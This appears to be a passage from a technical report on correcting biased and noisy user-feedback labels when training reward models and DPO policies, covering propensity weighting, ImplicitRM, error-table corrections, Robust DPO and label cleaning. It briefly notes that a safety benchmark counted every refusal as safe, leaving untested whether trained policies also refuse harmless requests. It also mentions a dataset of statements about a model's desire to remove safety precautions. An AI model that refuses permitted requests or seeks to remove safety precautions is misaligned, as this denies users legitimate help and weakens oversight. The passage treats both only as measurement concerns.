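A few hundred explicit ratings for each kind of task would be enough to estimate the propensity, which is the share of satisfied users who copy an answer. If 300 randomly chosen factual answers are rated and 60% of the ratings are positive, the satisfaction rate is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, which puts the propensity close to 0.5. The 2,000 expert reviews could cover about seven kinds of task at this precision. The log can then be used for finer comparisons. For example,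 if users copy 36% of answers about refunds, a propensity of 0.5 implies 72% satisfaction, provided satisfied users copy refund answers as readily as other factual answers.

The ratings must also measure the same thing as the copies. Experts judge whether an answer is correct, but users can be satisfied with a wrong one. Asking a random sample of users whether the answer solved their problem would match more closely. Neither approach fixes the cases where users copy a bad answer, because those labels are wrong rather than missing.

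### Positive-unlabelled learning

In this setting, known as *positive-unlabelled learning*, some positive examples have labels, and the remaining examples are a mixture of positives and negatives. The easiest version assumes that every positive has the same chance of a label. A model that treats unlabelled answers as negative then predicts the probability of satisfaction multiplied by that chance. Its scores are too low but still rank the answers correctly, and dividing them by the chance of a label corrects them. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls this assumption unlikely to hold in many situations, and adds that the chance of a label may depend on variables missing from the dataset.

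Policy training often compares answers to the same prompt, as DPO does. If users' propensity to copy depended only on the prompt, it would scale the copy rates of all those answers equally, and the best answer would still rank first. The large gap between factual and chat answers would therefore do less damage here than in a comparison across prompts. A propensity that depends on the answer itself is more dangerous, because if users copy code blocks more readily than equally good explanations, a policy trained on copies will learn to write code blocks.

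Separating satisfaction from propensity without ratings requires further assumptions. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) assumes that propensity depends on only a few known attributes, such as whether the user is on a phone. Propensity is then constant within each group that shares those attributes, but developers still need a way to find its value. They might assume that some recognisable type of answer satisfies everybody. If laptop users copy half of such answers, the propensity for laptops is 0.5.

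Bekker and colleagues tested joint estimation of the two quantities on eight datasets, hiding labels with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8. Their method almost always beat methods that assumed a constant propensity. But they supplied the method with the attributes that controlled the labelling, whereas the developers of an assistant would have to guess them.

Another approach is to assume a mathematical form for both quantities. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, showed that the data can determine them if each is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of the example's features, with different parameters. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) qualifies this result. The data can determine the two curves but not which one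 is satisfaction, because swapping them gives the same product. Rejchel and colleagues resolve this by assuming that satisfaction has the larger coefficients, which need not be true of users.

### Weighting by propensity

Once developers have estimated the propensities, they can use *inverse propensity weighting*, which gives an observed example more weight the less likely it was to appear. The usual version requires every example to have some chance of a label. That fails for copying, because in this model dissatisfied users never copy. Bekker and colleagues therefore use a variant that minimises

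$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[s_i\left(\frac{1}{e_i}\delta_1+\Big(1-\frac{1}{e_i}\Big)\delta_0\right)+(1-s_i)\,\delta_0\right]$$

Here *s* is 1 for a copied answer and 0 for an uncopied one, and *e* is the propensity. δ₁ is the model's loss on that answer if the user was satisfied, and δ₀ is its loss if the user was dissatisfied. With a propensity of 0.05, each copied chat answer counts as 20 positives and *minus* 19 negatives. The 30 copies therefore represent 600 satisfied users and reduce the 970 apparent negatives to 400, which matches the table.

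Small propensities make the result unstable. Among 1,000 chat answers, the number of copies typically varies by about five through chance, and multiplying by 20 produces an error of 11 percentage points in the satisfaction rate. For factual answers, the typical error is only three points. The developers would need about 14 times as many chat answers to match that precision. A log of a million exchanges may contain enough answers for a broad category, but not for every narrow topic.

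Saito and colleagues propose *clipping*, which replaces any propensity below a chosen floor with that floor. A floor of 0.1 would halve the random error for chat answers but also lower the estimated satisfaction from 60% to 30%. Clipping makes sense only when the reduction in random error outweighs the systematic error it adds.

Mistakes in the propensities also cause systematic errors, and Bekker and colleagues warn especially about propensity estimates that are too low. If developers put the chat propensity at 0.025 instead of 0.05, they get an impossible satisfaction rate of 120%. At 0.04 they would get 75%, which is also too high, but the error is much harder to notice.

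### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, a method that tries to learn satisfaction and propensity together from the log alone. It divides exchanges into four *latent* groups, meaning groups the log doesn't record. The last two columns below show the results of its formulas for the example's uncopied answers, calculated from the true satisfaction rates and propensities.

| Group | Satisfied | Inclined to copy | Share of uncopied factual answers | Share of uncopied chat answers |
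|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | 29% | 2% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | 43% | 59% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | 29% | 39% |

A copied answer always belongs to the positive and active group. For an uncopied answer, ImplicitRM multiplies the probabilities of the two conditions and divides by the total probability of no copy. If *q* is the estimated probability of satisfaction and *e* the estimated propensity, the positive and passive group gets *q*(1 − *e*)/(1 − *qe*). For factual answers this is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. (The published formulas also add a tiny constant to each group.)

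The group probabilities serve as soft labels for two small neural networks on top of a frozen language model. One network predicts satisfaction and the other predicts propensity, with the losses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big[w_i\log q_i+(1-w_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prop}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big[v_i\log e_i+(1-v_i)\log(1-e_i)\big]$$

The label *w* is the total probability of the two positive groups, and *v* is the total for the two active groups. Both are 1 for a copied answer. For an uncopied factual answer in the example, *w* is 0.43 and *v* is 0.29. Each training step computes these labels, then updates both networks while holding the labels fixed. The satisfaction network becomes the reward model.

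To test the method, Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings, reduced each rating to good or bad, and hid some of the good labels to imitate users who don't copy. They then measured how well each reward model predicted the true labels in an unaltered test set. The table gives R², the share of variation in those labels that the model explains.

| Dataset | Unlabelled treated as bad | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
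|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Most of the gain comes from no longer treating silence as a negative label, and several older methods also do this. ImplicitRM's lead over the best of them is 0.03 to 0.05, reported without error ranges, and on two of the datasets another method had a smaller average absolute error. Treating silence as negative does the most harm when few satisfied users act. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive approach was about 0.65 when 10% of good answers kept their labels and 0.10 when 90% did.

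### Is it unbiased?

Wang and colleagues describe the satisfaction loss as theoretically unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would compute if they knew every user's true opinion. Their theorem requires the estimated group probabilities to equal the true ones. But satisfaction and propensity are unknown, and ImplicitRM computes those probabilities from its own estimates of both.

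The factual answers show why this condition matters. Suppose the networks estimate 60% satisfaction and a propensity of 0.5. The formulas then count 43% of uncopied answers as satisfied, and adding the copied ones gives 60% overall, which matches the estimate. If the networks instead estimate 30% satisfaction and a propensity of 1, the formulas count no uncopied answers as satisfied, and the total is 30%. An estimate of 100% satisfaction and a propensity of 0.3 also reproduces itself. The same is true of any pair whose product is the observed copy rate of 30%, so training does not push a wrong pair toward the right one.

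The two losses are also mirror images, so they don't determine which network learns satisfaction and which learns propensity. That must depend on other things, such as the networks' starting values and when training stops. Bekker and colleagues discussed a loss of essentially the same form in 2018. They warned that it is a biased estimate of the true loss, and that a model predicting that everyone is satisfied gets a loss of zero, the best possible. For cases where good and bad examples overlap, they advised using joint estimation to find the propensities, then retraining the classifier with the weighted loss from the previous section.

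The experiments can't show whether ImplicitRM overcomes this difficulty in practice, because the simulated feedback is too simple. The derivation assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, willingness to act is independent of satisfaction. But in the simulation, satisfied users act with probability 1 and dissatisfied users with probability 0.5. This meets the assumption only if the prompt and answer completely determine whether the user is satisfied.

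This mismatch does not affect the labels, since a dissatisfied user never produces a positive signal whether or not they act. More seriously, Wang and colleagues then hide good labels at random until the chosen share remains, which gives every good answer the same propensity. Constant propensity is the easy case of positive-unlabelled learning. Their data therefore lack the kind of difference in propensity, such as that between factual and chat answers, that ImplicitRM is meant to handle.

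They found that freezing the propensity network lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.787 to 0.646, and concluded that propensities vary between examples. Given how they hid the labels, a more likely explanation is that the frozen network supplied the wrong values.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two policies by reinforcement learning, then had another model judge their answers to harmful requests from the HarmBench test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe answers was 83.8% after training with the naive reward model, 90.6% with the best of the other methods and 92.6% with ImplicitRM. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90.8%, 95.8% and 98.2%. The better reward models therefore improved the policies' scores, but the judge counted any refusal of a harmful request as safe, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the policies also refused more harmless requests. What happened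 with refusals in WildReward suggests that this is worth checking.

### Who chooses to rate

Users who volunteer explicit ratings are not a random sample either, so their ratings can't determine the propensities. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, surveyed 5,400 listeners of Yahoo's online radio service. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, 78% songs they hated, and only 37% songs they felt neutral about.

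The same listeners then rated ten randomly selected songs, and high ratings were many times rarer than among the songs they had chosen to rate. When a listener had rated the same song both times, the two ratings usually agreed, so the difference came mainly from which songs people rated. Part of the difference arose because the service adjusted what it played to each listener's taste.

Chat assistants probably have similar gaps. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were somewhat more likely to use the thumbs buttons. Of the 78 respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, over a third didn't know they could. The sample was mostly young and recruited partly from AI forums, so the percentages don't describe users in general. Asking for ratings doesn't necessarily help, because requests bring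 in some users who would otherwise stay silent but annoy others, which creates a different bias (*From customer survey feedback to software improvements*, 2025).

In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) drew one random sample of about 100,000 Bing Copilot conversations and a separate sample of 100,000 with a thumbs rating. They based most of their analysis on the random sample. Across kinds of work, the share of thumbs-up ratings had a correlation above 0.75 with a model's estimate of how often Copilot completed the task. Volunteered ratings may therefore show which broad kinds of task go well, even if the overall approval rate is wrong.

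The approval rate among submitted ratings can be very wrong. Suppose users are satisfied with 60% of 10,000 answers, and that 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The developers would receive 60 positive ratings and 120 negative ones, an approval rate of 33%. *CausalRM*, a related method for training reward models, reweights feedback from users with strong opinions using propensities, which are estimated probabilities that a user leaves feedback. But if the answers are otherwise alike, a propensity estimated from their content is the same for every rating, and reweighting leaves the approval rate at 33%.

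*Doubly robust estimation* offers some protection against bad propensities by adding a second model that predicts the missing ratings. In the form given by *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024), the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[\hat m_i+\frac{o_i\,(m_i-\hat m_i)}{\hat p_i}\right]$$

In training, *m* is the reward model's error on an answer, but the same formula can estimate a satisfaction rate if *m* is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 otherwise. Here *m̂* is the predicted value of *m*, *o* is 1 if a rating exists, and *p̂* is the estimated probability of a rating. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Suppose the model predicts 70% satisfaction when the true rate is 60%, and users rate a random one in ten answers. If the developers wrongly set the probability of a rating to 0.08, the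 estimate is 57.5%, which is off by 2.5 points, compared with ten for the model's prediction.

*TDR-CL* (2022) cautions that both models are usually at least slightly wrong, and that small propensities still make the estimate unstable. *StableDR* (2022) reduces the instability by keeping each example's weight between 0 and 1. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it explained only 18% of the variation on HelpSteer, but the method needs examples of both outcomes, so they had to treat unlabelled answers as bad. That makes it better suited to ratings than to copies. If only annoyed users leave ratings, a model trained on those ratings will also predict the missing ones badly.

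The assistant's developers can avoid much of this difficulty with their expert reviews, because they decide which answers the experts see. If they pick 2,000 exchanges at random from the million, every exchange has a known 0.2% chance of review. They can review rare kinds of task more heavily, as long as they record the chance each exchange had and weight the verdicts accordingly. If they send the experts only answers that users complained about, they will get many useful corrections but won't learn how often silent users were satisfied.

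## Correcting wrong labels with a small trusted set

Developers can also use the expert reviews to find out how often the log's labels are wrong. Each reviewed exchange has two labels, the expert's verdict and the one inferred from the user's behaviour. By comparing them, developers can adjust for errors across the whole log without knowing which labels are wrong, or try to find individual errors and remove them. Either approach can make the labels worse if users consistently misjudge some kind of answer.

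### The error table

Suppose the developers use all 2,000 reviews for this purpose, ignoring for now the ones they need for testing. They sent the experts extra exchanges about difficult requests, so half of the reviewed answers were bad.

| Expert's verdict | Logged as good | Logged as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 good answers | 800 | 200 |
| 1,000 bad answers | 300 | 700 |

If a share θ of all the answers in the log is good, the log should label 0.8θ + 0.3(1 − θ) of them as good. A logged rate of 70% therefore means a true rate of 80%. In general, let *p* be the logged rate, *a* the share of good answers logged as good, and *b* the share of bad answers logged as good. Then

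$$\theta=\frac{p-b}{a-b}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that judge answers, where the arithmetic is the same. Their formula for the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\theta)=\frac{1}{a-b}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\theta^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_g}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_b}}$$

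where *n* is the number of logged exchanges, and *m_g* and *m_b* are the numbers of reviewed good and bad answers. The estimate of 80% has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The rates *a* and *b* have standard errors of only 1.3 and 1.4 points, but dividing by *a* − *b*, here 0.5, doubles their combined effect. A larger log would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the reviews.

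This method is needlessly indirect for estimating the overall rate, since expert verdicts on 2,000 random exchanges would give a standard error of 0.9 points without the log. The table is more useful for small parts of the log. With 40 random reviews for each of 50 equally common topics, each topic's rate has a standard error of about six points. Combining the table with a topic's 20,000 logged exchanges reduces this to 2.2 points, provided users make errors at the same rates in every topic.

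It also matters which exchanges the experts review. If they saw only exchanges labelled "bad" in the log, none of the good answers they found would have a "good" label, and *a* would be zero in the table. Small counts are another problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the same correction to estimate how often language models recommend items that are in a catalogue. For one catalogue, an error rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected percentages were below zero.

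### Forward correction

Developers can also use the table while training a reward model. In *forward correction*, the model predicts the probability *q* that an answer is truly good, and the table converts this into the probability that the log calls it good:

$$P(\text{logged as good})=0.8\,q+0.3\,(1-q)$$

A prediction *q* of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and the training procedure compares 0.75 with the logged label. If the label is "bad", the loss is −log 0.25, or 1.39, instead of −log 0.1, or 2.30. The penalty is therefore smaller when the prediction conflicts with a label that is often wrong. For a group of similar answers with a logged rate of 70%, the loss is lowest when *q* is 0.8, the true rate. After training, the developers discard the table and use *q* as the score.

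Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, compared forward correction with *backward correction*, which adjusts the loss using the inverse of the table. In the example, each "good" label would count as 1.4 good labels and minus 0.4 bad ones. Backward correction gives the right loss on average for any model, while forward correction guarantees only that the best model is the same as with correct labels. Forward correction still did better in their experiments. Both methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is good or bad.

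### Gold Loss Correction

Patrini and colleagues estimated their table without any trusted labels, by looking for examples whose class was almost certain. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used a small trusted set instead. Their method, Gold Loss Correction, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data to predict the noisy label, errors included.
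2. Run it on the trusted examples. Average its predicted probabilities over all the examples whose true label is "good" to get the first row of the table, then do the same for each other label.
3. Train a new model on both sets, using the ordinary loss for trusted examples and forward correction for the rest.

The first step is necessary when the trusted examples have no noisy labels of their own. The assistant's developers could skip it, because they can count the logged labels of the reviewed exchanges. Averaging the classifier's probabilities also avoids the error of counting only its most likely labels. If it gives every good answer an 80% chance of a "good" label, that count would suggest that the log never mislabels a good answer.

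Hendrycks and colleagues added artificial errors to the labels in image and text datasets at eleven strengths, from none to the maximum. "Flip" errors change a label to a different one, while "uniform" errors replace it with a label drawn at random from all the classes. The table shows the error rate on correctly labelled test data, averaged over the eleven strengths.

| Dataset and trusted share | Errors | Trusted data only | All data, uncorrected | Gold Loss Correction |
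|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 0.1% | Flip | 80.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| House numbers, 0.1% | Uniform | 80.4% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| Small photographs, 5% | Flip | 39.6% | 53.3% | 6.6% |
| Small photographs, 5% | Uniform | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.0% |
| Film reviews, 5% | Flip | 36.9% | 49.2% | 25.2% |
| Film reviews, 5% | Uniform | 36.9% | 26.7% | 25.0% |

The smallest trusted share, 0.1%, is close to the 0.2% in the running example. At that share, the correction helped a lot against flips but very little against uniform errors, which favour no particular wrong answer. At a trusted share of 1%, it made the results for uniform errors on house numbers slightly worse (28.1%, compared with 25.5% without it).

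These averages probably overstate the benefit for a real log, because they include noise strengths at which most labels are wrong and the table in effect reverses them. In a more realistic test, the noisy labels came from a weak image classifier that was right 40% of the time. With 1% of the data trusted, Gold Loss Correction lowered the error rate only from 28.3% to 26.9%. On a dataset of a million clothing photographs from shopping sites, it reached 80.7% accuracy, against 79.0% for Patrini and colleagues' method, but the trusted set there contained 50,000 images.

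### Robust DPO

A preference pair is wrong if it marks the worse answer as better. Suppose this happens at random to a share ε of the pairs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here *L*(*w*, *l*) is the ordinary DPO loss with the answers in their labelled order, and *L*(*l*, *w*) is the loss with the order reversed. This is backward correction applied to pairs. At ε = 0.2 the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Out of ten pairs, the eight correct ones contribute 10.67 times the loss for the true order, and the two wrong ones subtract 0.67 times that loss, leaving exactly ten times the loss. The terms for the false order cancel.

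The cancellation holds only on average, and the random error grows quickly with the noise rate. The last column below gives the standard deviation that random flips add to the loss of one pair, as a multiple of the difference between that pair's two losses.

| Noise rate ε | Weight on labelled order | Weight on reversed order | Added standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
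| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 2.4 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 25 |

When close to half the labels are wrong, the result depends on a small difference between two large, opposing sums. At an error rate of exactly 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

The noise rate also has to be known fairly precisely. If experts check 200 pairs and find 80 wrong, the estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.035. Within one standard error of that estimate, the first weight ranges from 2.4 to 4.3. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on data kept out of training.

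Large weights also make Robust DPO keep pushing hard on pairs the policy has already learned, including mislabelled ones. In ordinary DPO, the push from a pair has a strength between 0 and 1, and it fades as the policy learns to rank the two answers as labelled. Robust DPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to this strength, so at ε = 0.4 it stays between 2 and 3.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on a small language model that completed film reviews and earned a higher reward for more positive ones. They flipped the labels on 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as DPO achieved with clean labels. The test was favourable because the flips were random, the loss used a known noise rate, and the task had a single clear aim.

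### Learned weights and data cleaning

An error table treats every "bad" label alike. A more flexible approach gives each example its own weight, chosen to lower the loss on the trusted set. A 2018 method by Ren and colleagues calculates how a small update on each example in a noisy batch would change that loss. It gives more weight to examples that would reduce the loss and none to those that would increase it. If a user complains about a correct refusal, learning from that complaint would probably worsen the model's predictions for refusals that experts approved, so the complaint would get no weight.

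Learned weighting can handle errors that depend on content, but only where the trusted set has similar content. Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with their own method, Gold Loss Correction. On small photographs with flip errors and 5% trusted data, learned weighting reduced the average error from 53.3% to 21.9%, while Gold Loss Correction reduced it to 6.6%. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, learned weighting had a higher error than no correction (70.0% against 54.4%). However, the comparison favoured Gold Loss Correction because the artificial errors followed a fixed table. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, lists loss correction and learned weighting alongside a third option, *label refurbishment*, which replaces each label with a mixture of that label and the model's prediction.

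Developers can also clean the data before training. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference pairs on four public datasets. Some methods used GPT-4o to score both answers, and others used reward models or simple measures of quality. Many had two versions, one that removed suspicious pairs and one that flipped their labels. Yeh and Li then trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each version of the data and scored each resulting model's answers with a separate reward model.

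| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs generally worked better than flipping them, and the majority vote was better than a single judge. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the vote had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Neither answer in those pairs was much good, so flipping the label didn't help. Some flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

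A reward model produced these scores, so the six reward models may have done well partly because they rate responses much as it does. GPT-4o's comparisons also favoured the vote with removal on all four datasets, though each comparison covered only 200 prompts. But with CPO, another way of training on preference pairs, the same cleaning lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31.

Yeh and Li could not measure how many wrong labels each method caught, because the datasets have no verified labels. The assistant's developers could measure this by running a filter on the reviewed exchanges and counting how many wrong labels and how many correct labels it removes. This would show, for example, whether the filter discards complaints from users who noticed something the reward models missed.

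### Finding errors during training

*SelectiveRM*, a method for training reward models, looks for labels that conflict with the model's predictions for similar answers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, base it on *optimal transport*, a way of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. The cost of matching label *i* with prediction *j* is

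$$C_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

The first term measures how different the two exchanges are, using numerical representations *z* from a frozen language model. The second is the loss between the label *r* and the prediction *r̂*. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share κ of the data and leaves out the examples that match worst. Suppose the model predicts that ten similar answers about refunds are all good, but two of them are labeled bad in the log. No nearby prediction matches those two labels, so with κ = 0.8 the method would leave them out of that update. Pan and colleagues found that κ should be roughly 1 minus the noise rate, which the developers could estimate from their reviews.

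They flipped labels in three rating datasets and measured each reward model's R² on correct test labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Forward correction | Best of the other methods | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.116 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.409 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.668 | 0.752 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM gained much more than forward correction but only slightly more than the best rival. Leaving out suspicious labels accounted for most of the gain on HelpSteer, where R² was 0.279 with this step alone and 0.308 when the cost also included similarity. The effect on trained policies was modest. Qwen2.5-7B answered 74.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests safely when trained with SelectiveRM, compared with 72.7% with the uncorrected reward model.

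*Reliability-Weighted DPO* makes a similar judgement about preference pairs. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the policy thinks the labelled order is right with probability *p*, the method sets the probability of seeing that label to

$$w\,p+(1-w)(1-p)$$

With *w* = 1 this is ordinary DPO, with *w* = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and with *w* = 0 it counts in reverse. Training starts with all weights at 1. The method then lowers the weights of pairs that the policy strongly contradicts, trains the policy again with the new weights, and repeats. A penalty on low weights keeps the weight at exactly 1 for pairs that the policy agrees with or contradicts only mildly.

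Luo and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the pairs. A reward model compared this model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models were equally good.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
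|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the true noise rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The two methods that adjust individual pairs did much better than robust DPO, but probably not because they found the flipped labels. Reliability-Weighted DPO flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11% to 13% of the correct pairs. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed order. It applied about the same correction to flipped and correct pairs, yet its results were just as good. Both methods also beat DPO even without added flips. They may help by correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, or by making the policy less confident in general.

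The information in one label is also limited. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a single vote for B could easily be sincere. Luo and colleagues show that even a method that knew the true preference rate, and initially considered a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether the vote had been flipped 30% of the time.

### Errors that depend on the content

Using one error table for the whole log means assuming that users make the same mistakes about every kind of answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the Rogan–Gladen formula on 65,704 pairs of review comments, lists this assumption as a limitation. The assumption fails in the medical-records example, where, as before, users show satisfaction with 20% of correct refusals and 60% of answers that wrongly hand over the records. Suppose this topic makes up a tenth of the log and a tenth of each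 of the two groups of reviews, and that 80% of answers are good in every topic.

| Topic | Good answers logged as good | Bad answers logged as good | Logged rate | Rate after correction with one table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 28% | −4% |
| Everything else | 780 of 900 | 240 of 900 | 75% | 89% |
| Whole log | 800 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 70% | 80% |

The corrected rate is accurate for the log as a whole but wrong for each of its two parts. Forward correction with this table would also make the reward model worse at judging refusals. It would change the refusal's satisfaction rate from 20% to an estimated 0% and leave the harmful answer's at 60%, increasing the harmful answer's advantage from 40 to 60 percentage points.

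Fiedler (2026) found the same effect with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Language models judged answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at recognising its wrong answers than Qwen's. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts on both models with one shared error table put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using a separate table for each model removed most of the error, but the interval widened to between 64 points behind and 53 ahead.

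*Prediction-powered inference* was more stable. It starts from human verdicts on a sample of each model's answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, relying on it less when it is uninformative. The method correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of 4.8.

The assistant's developers face a similar trade-off. A separate table for medical records would recover the true rate of 80%, because it would reflect that approval is a bad sign in this topic. But with only 200 reviews, the estimate would have a standard error of 8.4 points. Splitting the reviews across 50 topics, with 20 good and 20 bad answers in each, would raise the standard error to about 15 points, even in topics where the log is as informative as it is overall. Reviewing 40 randomly chosen answers from a topic and ignoring the log would give a more precise estimate.

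Methods that look for individual errors have the same difficulty. Four-fifths of the correct refusals in the log have a "bad" label, so a filter like SelectiveRM might treat the correct labels on the remaining fifth as errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. Luo and colleagues simulated label flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the estimated and true preferences was 0.59 with DPO and 0.57 with Reliability-Weighted DPO, compared with 0.15 when the labels were correct.

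The developers therefore need to choose in advance the areas where users are likely to misjudge answers, such as refusals, unwelcome news and specialist advice, and check each one separately. If experts approve just 25 refusals and only five of those are labelled good in the log, the estimated rate is 20%, with a standard error of eight percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the overall rate of 80% doesn't apply to refusals.

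## How much the plentiful data is worth

In the running example, logged exchanges outnumber expert reviews by 500 to one. Which source contains more information also depends on how often the logged labels are wrong and whether the errors are random or systematic. A million labels with random errors can be worth tens of thousands of clean ones. If the errors skew in one direction by five percentage points, the same million labels may be worth only about 100 reviews, and pooling the two sources does far more harm than ignoring the log.

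### The discount for random errors

Suppose developers score each good answer +1 and each bad answer −1, and want to know the average score for some kind of answer. If 60% of the answers are good, the average is 0.2. Now suppose a logging fault flips a random 40% of the labels. Flipping shrinks the average by a factor of 1 − 2ε, where ε is the noise rate, so it falls to 0.04. Individual scores vary about as much as before. The developers are now looking for a signal one-fifth as large against the same background. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so they need 25 times as many. In general, *N* noisy labels are worth roughly

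$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx(1-2\varepsilon)^2N$$

clean ones.

| Noise rate | Value of one label, compared with a clean one | Value of a million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 640,000 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 360,000 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 160,000 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 40,000 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 49% | 0.0004 | 400 |

Even at 40% noise, the log would be worth 20 times as much as the 2,000 reviews. Its value drops steeply after that, reaching zero at 50% noise.

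The approximation works best when good and bad answers are about equally common. If 90% of answers are good, a million labels with 40% noise are worth about 15,000 clean ones. The formula also assumes that the developers know the noise rate. If they believe it is 40% when it is 42%, they will underestimate the difference between any two kinds of answer by a fifth but still rank them correctly.

The same factor appears in the theory of preference learning. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse a family of training methods that includes DPO. They represent prompts as points that cluster around one of two directions, depending on which of two single-token answers is better. To keep the trained model's error near zero, the number of preference pairs must grow at least as fast as

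$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here γ measures how tightly the prompts cluster. Going from 10% to 40% noise multiplies the required number of pairs by 16, and halving γ multiplies it by another four.

Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements about a model's own inclinations, with up to half of the labels flipped. In one set, about the desire to remove safety precautions, the model's internal representations of the two groups of prompts were fairly close together, and accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly as more labels were flipped. In another set, the groups were more than three times as far apart, and accuracy held up until a larger share of the labels was flipped. A log might therefore be accurate enough to teach an assistant that crashing code is bad, but far too noisy to teach it which of two plausible tax answers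 is right.

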